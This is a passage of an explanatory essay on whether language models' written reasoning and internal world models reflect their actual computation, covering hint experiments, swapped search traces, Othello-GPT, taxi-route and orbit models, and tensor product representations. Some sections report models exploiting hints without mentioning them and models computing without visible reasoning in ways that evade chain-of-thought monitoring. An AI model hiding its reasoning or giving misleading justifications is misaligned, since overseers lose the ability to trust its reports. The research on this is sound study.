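An account can be incomplete and still be accurate in what it includes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint experiments fail to distinguish incomplete accounts from inaccurate ones. A model's computation involves a huge number of activations, most of which a few sentences must leave out. If a model omits the hint only because it can't include everything, it should mention the hint in some attempts.

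Three small models wrote many chains of thought for each question. With the professor hint, gemma-3-4b had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning the professor at least once in sixteen attempts, but the other two models stayed below 50 per cent. With the data tag, further attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention. Selection may therefore explain some omissions but probably not all, and a reader normally sees only one chain of thought.

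Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether a chain of thought affects the answer when it leaves out the hint. Suppose a model answers A, but switches to C when the question includes a professor's opinion, and its chain of thought never mentions the professor. The opinion could have influenced the answer directly, since it is still in the model's context when the model answers, or it could have influenced the chain of thought, which then led to C. To separate these routes, they removed the opinion from the question but kept the chain of thought that the model had written under its influence. If C is still more likely than in the original run without the opinion, the chain of thought must be responsible. They also did the reverse, keeping the opinion in the question and inserting the chain of thought from the run without it.

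Both routes mattered, and their relative strength varied with the model and the task. The direct route was usually stronger with the data tag, which gives the answer away. In a check against human judgements, the language model used to detect mentions of the hint missed about two thirds of them, so some of the texts counted as not mentioning the hint may have done so.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't prove that the written steps have no effect on the answer. If the result holds, these chains of thought do affect it, but that doesn't make them faithful. The model may argue for C on scientific grounds when it would not have written that argument without the professor's hint. The argument can then make C more likely and still mislead the reader about why the model chose it.

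How much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning varies. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, and Young reports that the effect on the answer differed greatly from task to task.

### Solving one maze while describing another

Chains of thought in English are hard to check because people can disagree about what a step means or whether it is correct. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes of 30 by 30 cells, a task in which a program can check every step. Before each path, the training text contained a trace, a record of how a standard search algorithm called A* had found it.

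A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next. For each cell, it adds the number of steps taken from the start to the number of steps that would remain if there were no walls. A cell four steps from the start, with the goal three columns to the right and two rows up, gets 4 + 5 = 9. A* repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest total, marks it as closed and adds its free neighbours to the list, until it closes the goal. The trace records each cell A* adds or closes, along with its two step counts. A trace is valid if A* could have carried out every step in it in that maze and the steps lead to the path the model gives.

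For comparison, Valmeekam and colleagues trained other models on the same mazes and paths but swapped the traces around, so that each maze came with the search of a different maze. They then tested the models on new mazes of the type they had been trained on:

| Type of maze | Traces in training | Correct paths | Valid traces among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors without loops | None | 10.0% | – |
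| Corridors without loops | Same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Corridors without loops | Different maze | 83.3% | 0% |
| Randomly placed walls | Same maze | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Different maze | 89.1% | 0% |

The models with swapped traces write a detailed search that doesn't fit the maze they are given, then usually give a correct path. Their text has the form of a search, but it can't describe how they found the path. Anyone who saw only the format of the text and the correct answers would wrongly infer that the models run A*.

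It is less clear whether the models trained on the right traces use them. They might well, since nearly all of their correct paths through corridor mazes followed a valid trace. To find out, someone would have to change a step in the trace and see whether the path changes accordingly. The standard for validity is also strict, because a single illegal step invalidates a trace that may be thousands of symbols long, even if the rest is a proper search.

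Still, correct paths came with valid traces less often on harder mazes. In a separate experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 symbols. On new mazes that required traces in that range, 87.9 per cent of its correct paths came with a valid trace. On mazes that required 4,000 to 4,500 symbols, it found a correct path only 16.2 per cent of the time. Barely half of those paths came with a valid trace, and the rest followed a search that contained a mistake.

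Further training can also weaken the link. Developers commonly train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, regardless of the chain of thought. When Valmeekam and colleagues did this to the model trained on random walls and the right traces, its share of correct paths rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of those paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. The corridor model's traces stayed about as valid as before. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper about these experiments, describes this as unsurprising because the reward does not depend on what the trace contains. Young reports a similar result from Chen and colleagues. When training led models to exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

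These experiments show that a model can benefit from writing steps without benefiting from what the steps mean to a reader. They don't show that the steps large language models write are as irrelevant to the answer as a swapped trace. The models with swapped traces learned from text that had no bearing on the maze, whereas ordinary training text is full of explanations that do bear on their conclusions. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they trained an existing language model, Qwen3-8B, on the mazes, but that training also included swapped traces.

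### Computation that has to go through the text

There is also good reason to expect that answers sometimes depend on the written steps. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each runs once for every word or word fragment. Attention in one layer can draw only on what the layer below has computed for the text so far, so a result from the last layer can reach the first only by influencing which word the model writes next. That word then goes into the first layer, and all the layers run again. If each step of a calculation needs the previous step's result, and there are more steps than the layers can handle in one run, some results have to pass through the text.

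Repeated squaring is an example. Start with 3, square it, keep only the last three digits and repeat:

3 → 9 → 81 → 561 → 721 → 841

Suppose a model has 32 layers and needs two of them for each squaring. Without writing anything down, it can square at most 16 times in a row. If it writes down each result, it only has to square once between results, and it can continue for as long as it has room for text. Small numbers allow shortcuts, such as memorising the whole sequence. But if the numbers are very large, and the model keeps only the remainder after dividing each result by a number whose factors nobody knows, there is no known way to avoid computing the results one at a time.

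Other problems can be solved in fewer sequential steps than people usually take. People add up a list of 1,000 numbers one after another, but a network can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and finish after ten rounds. In a maze, a network that has worked out which cells are one step apart can combine these links to find which are at most two steps apart, then four, then eight. Ten doublings cover 1,024 steps, more than a grid of 900 cells could require. It is unknown whether the models with swapped traces do anything like this, but a model does not have to write out a search to solve a maze of this size.

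Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what transformers can compute with different numbers of written steps. The number of steps may grow with the length of the input, n, but the number of layers stays fixed:

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve |
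| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can, among other things |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that ordinary algorithms can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states and moves from one to another as it reads its input. For example, if five people in a row of chairs keep swapping seats, the states are the 120 possible arrangements, and each swap turns one into another. A transformer can follow a list of swaps of any length if it writes down the new arrangement after each one. Without written steps, it almost certainly can't do this for lists of every length. It can combine swaps in pairs, as with the sums, but a long enough list will need more rounds of combining than the transformer has layers.

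Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer with T written steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T simple gates ("and", "or" and "not") can solve. Intuitively, it can write down the output of one gate at each step. They also trained transformers on repeated squaring, on combining rearrangements such as the seat swaps, and on working out the output of circuits. A few layers were enough when the models used written steps, but models without them needed a great many layers or failed.

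These theorems are about slightly idealised transformers, and their claims about what is impossible without written steps rest on unproved conjectures that most experts believe. They concern what a transformer could compute with the right weights, which training may never find. Within those limits, they show that if a model reliably solves a problem that takes more successive steps than its layers can perform, its answer has to depend on what it wrote.

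This is compatible with the hint experiments, because following a hint takes so little computation that a model can do it within its layers while writing almost anything. The experiments therefore test chains of thought on tasks where the model least needs them to reach its answer. A model's failure to mention a hint reveals little about whether it relies on its written steps in a long calculation.

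A written step describes only part of the computation, even when the model relies on that step. After writing 81, a model may produce 561 by a method that has nothing in common with long multiplication. The text would correctly record the order of the intermediate results but leave out everything between them. At best, the mapping from the computation to the text is a homomorphism that maps many different internal processes to the same written line.

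Models are also becoming able to compute more without writing. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) ("AI learns 'mental arithmetic' and can evade monitoring?") reports that in the institute's tests, without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

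A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes the next word, so it can complete more successive steps without writing than its number of layers would otherwise allow. GPT-6 Astra reportedly has this design (draganover, 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*). A newer model may therefore be able to solve internally a problem that an older model could solve only by writing out its steps, even if both write the same steps.

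## Game boards, street maps and orbits

A list of moves in a board game doesn't state where the pieces are, just as a list of turns through a city doesn't include the street map. A model that continues such lists correctly may seem to have worked out the board or the map. Researchers can test this more cleanly than claims about English because they know the exact board position or street map behind each list.

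### What correct continuations require

Suppose a piece starts on the first square of a row of three, and each move takes it one square to the left (L) or to the right (R). Moves off the row are illegal. A machine can check any list of moves with three states, one for each square, if it stops and rejects the list at the first illegal move:

| State | After L | After R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | illegal | 2 |
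| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | illegal |

After the history R, the piece is on square 2, and after RR it is on square 3. Another R is legal from square 2 but not from square 3, so a machine that makes no mistakes must be in different states after these two histories.

The same holds for any deterministic system. If the system is in the same state after two histories, it will respond identically to whatever follows. So if some continuation is legal after only one of the histories, the system's response to it must be wrong in one of the two cases.

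The histories R and RRL both end on square 2, so they permit the same continuations and the machine can treat them alike. In the late 1950s the mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode used this reasoning to determine exactly how many states a machine needs. Two legal histories belong to the same group exactly when they permit the same continuations. If the number of groups is finite, the smallest machine that is always right has one state per group.

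Looking one move ahead isn't always enough to separate the groups. On a row of five squares, both moves are legal from squares 2, 3 and 4, so only longer sequences of moves distinguish them. For example, LL is legal from square 3 but not from square 2.

This makes it risky to conclude much from a model that is nearly always right about the next move. Vafa, Chen and colleagues give an extreme example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). Two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the grid is full. A program that stores nothing about the state of the grid and picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

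The theorem also doesn't specify how a system stores the distinctions it needs. A machine could record the square as a number, as the positions of two switches or as the complete list of moves so far. The requirement is particularly weak for a transformer, which can reread its whole input before every prediction. Different histories are different texts, so a system that keeps the text already distinguishes them. It still has to work out which moves are legal, but the theorem doesn't require it to use squares to do so.

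### What an agent's choices reveal

There is a related theorem about agents, systems that choose actions in order to reach goals. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that an agent can do without an internal model of the world, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment responds to actions. They make these assumptions:

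- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. At least two actions are available, every state is reachable from every other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes.
- The agent always makes the same choice when it has the same history and the same goal.
- Its goals can consist of up to n sub-goals in a fixed order, and can offer alternatives ("do this or that"). For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

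The proof uses goals with two incompatible alternatives. Suppose a lever switches on a light with a probability we don't know. We ask the agent either to press a red button and then make the light come on at most 13 times in 20 pulls, or to press a green button and then make it come on more than 13 times. If the true probability is 70 per cent, a good agent presses green. If we raise the limit from 13 to 14, it presses red, because "at most 14" is now the more likely outcome. We can infer from the point where its choice changes that the light comes on about 14 times in 20.

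For a transition with true probability P, the error of such an estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When P is 70 per cent, the estimate is off by at most about 7 percentage points if the agent can handle goals with 101 sub-goals and succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent. The estimate is more accurate if the agent can handle longer goals. In a simulated environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities fairly well even from agents that failed completely at some goals. They also proved that the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate results need not reveal the probabilities even roughly.

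The theorem shows that an outsider who knows which action the agent would choose for each history and goal can calculate a model of the world. The paper's title is easy to read as a claim that the agent stores this model, but the theorem does not establish that. The agent might choose by consulting a stored model, but it might also look up its choices in an enormous table in which nothing corresponds to the lever. The calculation works equally well in both cases, so, as with the bracket counter, the reconstructed structure may exist only in the observer's notes. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan.

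The term "world model" causes part of the difficulty. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use it for anything from video generators to learned simulators, and one can even regard a policy, a rule for choosing actions, as implicitly containing a world model. People have also misread the good regulator theorem of 1970 as proof that whatever controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that it proves only, under strong assumptions, that the controller must have a deterministic policy. A controller that does the same thing in every state meets that requirement without modeling the system.

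Their own theorem is much more informative, and its assumptions may be stricter than necessary. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that can't see the whole state of their environment. The paper also shows that the theorem holds for less general agents, since the proof needs only goals that combine two different sub-goals. But neither version describes the inside of an agent, and a model that continues lists of moves may not have goals in the required sense, so researchers have to examine such a model to find out what it contains.

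### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A legal move places a disc on an empty square so that a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of one or more of the opponent's discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's own. Those discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares such as C5, with no rules, no board and no indication that C5 is next to C4. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal in only 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. It had not simply memorised games, since a copy trained without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, had an error rate of 0.02 per cent.

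To find out whether the model keeps track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, but probes with a hidden layer did very well. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then tried different labels. They asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and linear probes became almost perfect:

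| Labels | Method | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | No model: most common label at that stage of the game | 61.8% |
| Black, white, empty | Linear probe | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Probe with a hidden layer | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear probe | 99.6% |

On an untrained network, the probes with a hidden layer got only about three quarters of the squares right, so their accuracy on the trained network did not come from the probes alone. The linear probes for colour failed because the players take turns, so a direction in the activations that stands for "mine" means black on one move and white on the next. Labelling squares relative to the player whose turn it is suits the task, since the rule for legal moves is the same for both players. Someone who had tried only linear probes for black and white might have wrongly concluded that the model has no accurate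 representation of the board.

The researchers also edited the board. Suppose Black opens with C5, which turns the white disc on D5 black. In this notation letters stand for rows and numbers for columns, so the middle of the board looks like this:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | | | | |
| **C** | | | black | |
| **D** | | black | black | |
| **E** | | white | black | |
| **F** | | | | |

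White can now move to C4, C6 or E6. If D5 were white, C6 would no longer be legal, but B5, D3 and F5 would be. So if the model uses its internal board, changing its representation of D5 to white should change its predictions in the same way, even though the list of moves it has read stays the same. No real game can lead to this altered board, so the model can't have learned the answer from an example.

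Li and colleagues made 1,000 edits of this kind that led to possible boards and 1,000 that led to impossible ones. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the new contents of the square, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it on possible boards, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on impossible ones. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by just adding the vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations. When they added the vector for "empty" to erase a disc, errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

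Othello-GPT's board is therefore decodable and causally used. In this debate's terms, the mapping from lists of moves to boards is a homomorphism, because many lists lead to the same board, and adding a move to any of them changes the board in the same way. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a mapping of a world that is "ideally a homomorphism".

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) uses this case to argue that language models represent the world. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes four conditions that are jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that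 behaviour. The board seems to meet all four, and the edits to impossible boards are especially good evidence for the last.

The board doesn't explain everything the model does. In positions from about the middle of the game onward, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of them may be legal moves, so the model might use shortcuts that don't need the whole board. Editing the board still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the model probably uses both the board and shortcuts.

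### One rule or hundreds?

A person following a game would update the board after every move. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, too few for one update per move in a game of up to 60 moves, so it has to work out each board largely in parallel.

jylin04, JackS, Karvonen and Rager (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, examined how it does this and concluded that it probably uses many independent rules for small parts of the board. One rule applies when someone has just played A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards one player. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then have to correct the result.

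The step from the board to the legal moves looks similar. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. Individual neurons in three layers reliably detected about 75 per cent of these patterns. When the researchers disabled such neurons, the probability of the corresponding move usually fell, by 1.5 per cent on average, while the probabilities of other moves barely changed. Other neurons respond mainly to how far the game has progressed, which is useful because a move to a corner is impossible in the first few turns. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) automates the search for such neurons with decision trees, which predict a neuron's activity from the answers to up to four questions about the board.

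As with the heuristics for arithmetic, many local rules may together form an algorithm. A reader of the 2024 post explained why the algorithm would be hard to see. A short program for finding legal moves contains a loop, but the processor running it just carries out one local check after another. If all the checks happened at once, as in a transformer, nobody would see the loop. The rules might still have a short description, such as "do this for every square in every direction". Another reader pointed out that any method has to check each square for a legal move, so separate neurons for separate squares may be close to the best this type of model can do.

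These are good replies to the claim that the model has no algorithm, which jylin04 and colleagues offered only as their best guess. They don't show that Othello-GPT has a compact algorithm, and its occasional illegal moves suggest that its rules don't fit together perfectly. Either way, the dispute is about how the model computes the board and the moves, and the edits show that the board is there. Someone who inferred from the model's legal moves that it contains a board would have been right, but they would probably have been wrong to infer that it applies the rulebook's rule, which is the same for every square.

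### Taxi routes without a street map

Li and colleagues also trained a version of Othello-GPT on championship games, and probes with a hidden layer could decode about nine tenths of the board's squares from it. Vafa and colleagues tested both versions with a method based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. If two different openings lead to the same board, the same continuations are legal after both, so a model that tracks the board should accept the same continuations. The version trained on random games passed this test 98 per cent of the time, and the version trained on championship games almost never passed. They then had the models play whole games, replacing one move in ten with a random legal move. The random-games version still completed 97 per cent of its games without an illegal move, while the championship version completed only 5 per cent. So probes can decode most of the board from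 a model that cannot use it reliably in unfamiliar games.

Their main experiment used taxi routes in Manhattan, which they represented as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east", but no map. One model learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under varying traffic, and a third from random walks through the city.

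All three seemed to have learned one. Their top prediction for the next turn was legal nearly 100 per cent of the time, and for new pairs of intersections, the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one in 97 per cent of cases. The remaining tests gave a different picture:

| | Shortest routes | Shortest in traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
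| Accepts the same continuations after different routes to the same place | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes when 1% of turns are random detours | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes when 10% are | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes when 75% are | 0% | 0% | 74% |

Each detour replaced the model's turn with another legal one, and the destination could always still be reached, so a driver with a street map could have found a new route.

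Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. They kept the intersections in their true places and used real streets wherever a route allowed it. When a route took a turn that doesn't exist, they added the street that kept as much of the remaining route valid as possible. The resulting maps included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others on bridges. For comparison, they drew a map from correct routes with random errors inserted at the error rate of the model trained on random walks. This map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors are not just random mistakes by a system with a correct map.

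Probes could decode the current intersection from most of these models' activations, but this information was not a usable map of the city, which would also include which streets leave each intersection and where they lead. A decodable location is therefore weaker evidence of a map than it seems.

Some of the tests are stricter than they look, though. To pass the test in the second row of the table, a model had to accept every one of up to 30 sampled continuations, each a complete route, and it failed if it gave any turn a probability below 1 per cent. When Vafa and colleagues looked only one turn ahead, the model trained on random walks scored 100 per cent instead of 50. That model also coped well with detours, so it must have learned a good deal about the streets. The model trained on shortest routes had never seen a route recover from a wrong turn, so it may have coped less well with detours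 because it lacked practice as well as a map.

Apart from the probe, these tests use only the models' outputs, and bad output doesn't prove that a structure is missing. Yetman gives the example of someone who reliably gets lost in Toronto because they hold a correct map the wrong way round. In principle, a taxi model might contain a better map than we would infer from its routes. To find out, someone would have to edit its representation of a street, as Li and colleagues did for a square on the game board, and see whether its routes change accordingly.

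General language models showed a similar mismatch on a simple puzzle about three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the complete seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it gave consistent verdicts on further clues in only 21 per cent of cases. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the researchers had to test it through prompts because they could not see its probabilities.

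### Orbits without gravity

In the early 17th century the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This predicts the planet's path very well without explaining it. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipse from a force between the planet and the sun, which grows with their masses m₁ and m₂ and shrinks with the square of the distance r between them:

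F = G m₁m₂ / r²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained on the paths of planets would learn the gravitational force that shapes them. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it only the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in positions in systems that were not in its training data.

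They then trained the model further to predict the force on a planet, giving it the true forces for 1 per cent of the positions in our solar system. A few examples should have been enough if the model already computed something like Newton's force, but its predictions were poor. In a larger experiment with thousands of solar systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's. One of them was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The program did find Newton's law in all five samples when it fitted the predictions of a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

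The odd formulas are weaker evidence than the poor predictions. A program that searches for formulas will find one for almost any set of numbers, so the formulas don't show that the model contains five false laws of gravity. Vafa and colleagues say only that the model extrapolates as if it had constructed a different law for each sample.

The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but that mass barely affects its path, so the positions don't reveal it. The test could also be called unfair for this reason. The researchers largely dealt with this by including two true force values from each test system in the further training, so that the model only had to work out how the force changes with distance. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and got nearly the same results.

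In a smaller test, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to estimate the force at the rest. The numbers weren't labeled as forces in the prompt, and most of the estimates were poor. Newton's law surely appears many times in these models' training data, so a model may be able to state a law without applying it where it would help.

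Vafa and colleagues used the row of five squares and Othello to study what such models learn instead. They gave trained models small new tasks in which the right answer depended only on the position, and checked which positions the models treated alike. The models tended to treat different positions alike if the same next moves were legal from them, as with the middle squares of the row. When the researchers trained one Othello model to output the whole board, it often produced a wrong board that still had the right legal moves. This suggests that the models had mainly learned the distinctions needed to predict the next move.

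After training on Othello games, a transformer could learn to tell which player had more discs with 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for a network without that training. Comparing disc counts is a different task from listing legal moves, so the transformer must have already learned something about the board beyond which moves were legal.

Predicting an orbit does not require calculating a force either. A model given enough of a planet's path can fit an ellipse to it and continue along the curve, as Kepler did. Vafa and colleagues simulated planets that don't affect each other, and for such planets Kepler's and Newton's methods give the same predictions.

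In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit model's failure to find forces to the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own symbol, so at the start of training the model had no information about which intervals were close together. Even after training, the best linear probe accounted for only 86 per cent of the variation in the coordinates, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. A model can hardly compute a force that depends on distance without accurate distances, although it might have stored them in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

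Liu and colleagues therefore gave new models the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up from one prediction to the next, so the researchers added noise to the positions during training to make the models more robust. The models learned to fit ellipses when they could attend to a long stretch of the path, but represented Newtonian forces when they could attend only to the most recent positions.

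There is a good reason why this restriction makes a difference. If the time between positions is short, then approximately:

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

For example, an object that was at 10 and is now at 13 would reach 16 if no force acted on it. If it only reaches 15.5, acceleration accounts for the difference of 0.5. Computing the acceleration is a direct way to predict the next position from just two, whereas a long path is easy to fit with a curve.

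Even this setup does not strictly require a model to compute forces. The sun's pull was the same in every example, so two positions close together nearly determine the whole ellipse, and a model could in principle work out the ellipse first. The researchers also helped the models by choosing a restriction that fits Newton's theory, in which the future depends only on the present position and velocity. But the restriction contains no formula for gravity, and the models learned that part from the orbits.

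## Symbol structures in vectors

Othello-GPT can represent a game with a fixed set of features, one for each combination of a square and its contents. Sentences have no fixed layout like the board's, and the same noun can be the subject of one sentence and the object of the next. Eighty nouns and sixteen verbs can form 102,400 sentences like "The spy helped the poet". A system that handles them all would seem to need parts it can recombine, and the strongest argument that the structure must be inside the system starts from this apparent need.

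### Why some abilities come together

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used "systematicity" for the fact that anyone who can think that Ann introduced Bill to Claire can also think that Bill introduced Claire to Ann. They attributed it to constituent structure, which the vectors in a neural network need not have.

A language could have only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, where R is a relation such as "sees". A mind could store all four as a list, which may well be the most efficient method for such a small language. But *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* argues that a list doesn't explain why all four are present. If every mind that speaks the language has all four sentences, the explanation must describe the sentences as having parts. The argument concerns only why the sentences always occur together, so it allows that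 a system without parts could produce them.

Even symbols don't explain this automatically. A symbolic system could allow a only in first position, and it would then lack bRa. The paper answers that such a restriction would be an extra rule that needs its own reason, whereas a network needs extra arrangements to get the complete set. Training might supply those arrangements.

Aydede's *Language of Thought* describes the dilemma that Fodor and Pylyshyn posed for people who model the mind with neural networks. If the vectors in a network have no constituent structure, the network can't explain systematicity. If they do, and the network's operations respond to that structure, the network merely implements a language of thought, as a chip implements a program, and offers psychology nothing new.

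### Two letters in one vector

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky agreed that networks are not automatically systematic. In the late 1980s he proposed the tensor product representation, a way to build structure out of vectors.

Let A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3. If a network represents a pair of letters by adding their numbers, CA and AC both come to 4 and the order is lost. Smolensky's method gives each position a vector too, and multiplies each letter by the vector for its position before adding. Here the first position has the vector (1, 1) and the second has (1, −1):

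| Pair | First letter × (1, 1) | Second letter × (1, −1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA | (3, 3) | (1, −1) | (4, 2) |
| AC | (1, 1) | (3, −3) | (4, −2) |

Half the sum of the two entries gives the first letter, and half their difference gives the second. For (4, 2) these are 3 and 1, so the pair is CA. For (4, −2) these are 1 and 3, so the pair is AC.

Smolensky calls the letters fillers and the positions roles. The role vectors have to point in independent directions. If the two positions had the vectors (1, 1) and (2, 2), CA and AB would both come to (5, 5), making them indistinguishable.

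In a realistic case the fillers are vectors too. The tensor product multiplies every entry of the filler by every entry of the role, which gives a grid of numbers. If "dogs" is (2, 5) and the role of object is (1, −1), the grid for "dogs as object" has the rows (2, −2) and (5, −5). The representation of "cats chase dogs" is the sum of the grids for "cats as subject", "chase as verb" and "dogs as object". "Dogs chase cats" uses the same vector for "dogs" but has a different sum. A system with vectors for the words and the roles can therefore represent every combination of them, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for.

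This did not satisfy Fodor and Brian McLaughlin, who stipulated in 1990 that a classical constituent must be present whenever the whole is present. For example, "Ann" is on the page whenever "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" is. But (4, 2) contains no A, because both numbers depend on both letters. As Aydede reports their argument, such a vector can at most represent a structure; it doesn't have one, and constituents that aren't there can't cause anything.

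The philosopher Tim van Gelder accepted the description but not the conclusion. Classical symbols are concatenative, meaning that the whole literally contains its parts. Van Gelder thought reliable procedures for making the whole from its parts and getting the parts back were enough. He saw the two camps as having "two very different ways of implementing compositional structure".

The letters show that the difference between the two ways can be small. If the positions had the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), CA would be (3, 1), with the two letters side by side. The vector (4, 2) is a rotated and stretched version of this. A single neuron that adds half the first entry and subtracts half the second recovers the second letter, whatever the first one is. Anything that depends on this neuron depends on the A in CA, so the A has effects. However, (4, 2) is also the sum of (4, 0) and (0, 2), and of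 infinitely many other pairs. What the rest of the network does with the vector determines which parts are the real ones.

In 1997, Aydede argued that a language of thought had never required concatenation. If a network's vectors have a syntax, and its operations respond to that syntax, then the network has one, though perhaps of a new kind. This seems right. Smolensky had shown that networks could use such vectors, and in 1990 David Chalmers had trained one to turn the vector for an active sentence directly into the vector for its passive. But nobody knew whether powerful networks would develop vectors like Smolensky's through ordinary training.

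### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, set out to answer this. Smolensky is one of the four researchers, so they are testing his own proposal. Their method, DISCOVER, has three steps:

1. The researchers choose a set of fillers and roles and use them to describe every input.
2. They fit a formula that turns these descriptions into vectors as close as possible to the network's own.
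3. They give the network new inputs, replace its vectors with the formula's, and check whether the output is still correct.

If f₁, f₂ and so on are the filler vectors and r₁, r₂ and so on are the role vectors, the formula is:

vector = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product. W is a grid of weights that rotates, stretches and resizes the sum to fit the network's vectors, and b is a fixed vector. Fitting the formula means finding values for all of these.

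This is more demanding than a probe, which can extract one kind of information and ignore the rest. The formula has to reproduce enough of the whole vector for the network to keep working.

The simplest example is a recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters. Its first half compresses a list into a single vector of 64 numbers, and its second half writes the letters out backwards. McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies, all of which got every new list right. A network can't do this without storing which letters it has read and in what order, so the question is how it stores them. They tried five sets of roles, shown here for the list Q M Z C:

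| Roles | Q | M | Z | C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position from the left | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 6 |
| Position from the right | 4th | 3rd | 2nd | 1st | 6 |
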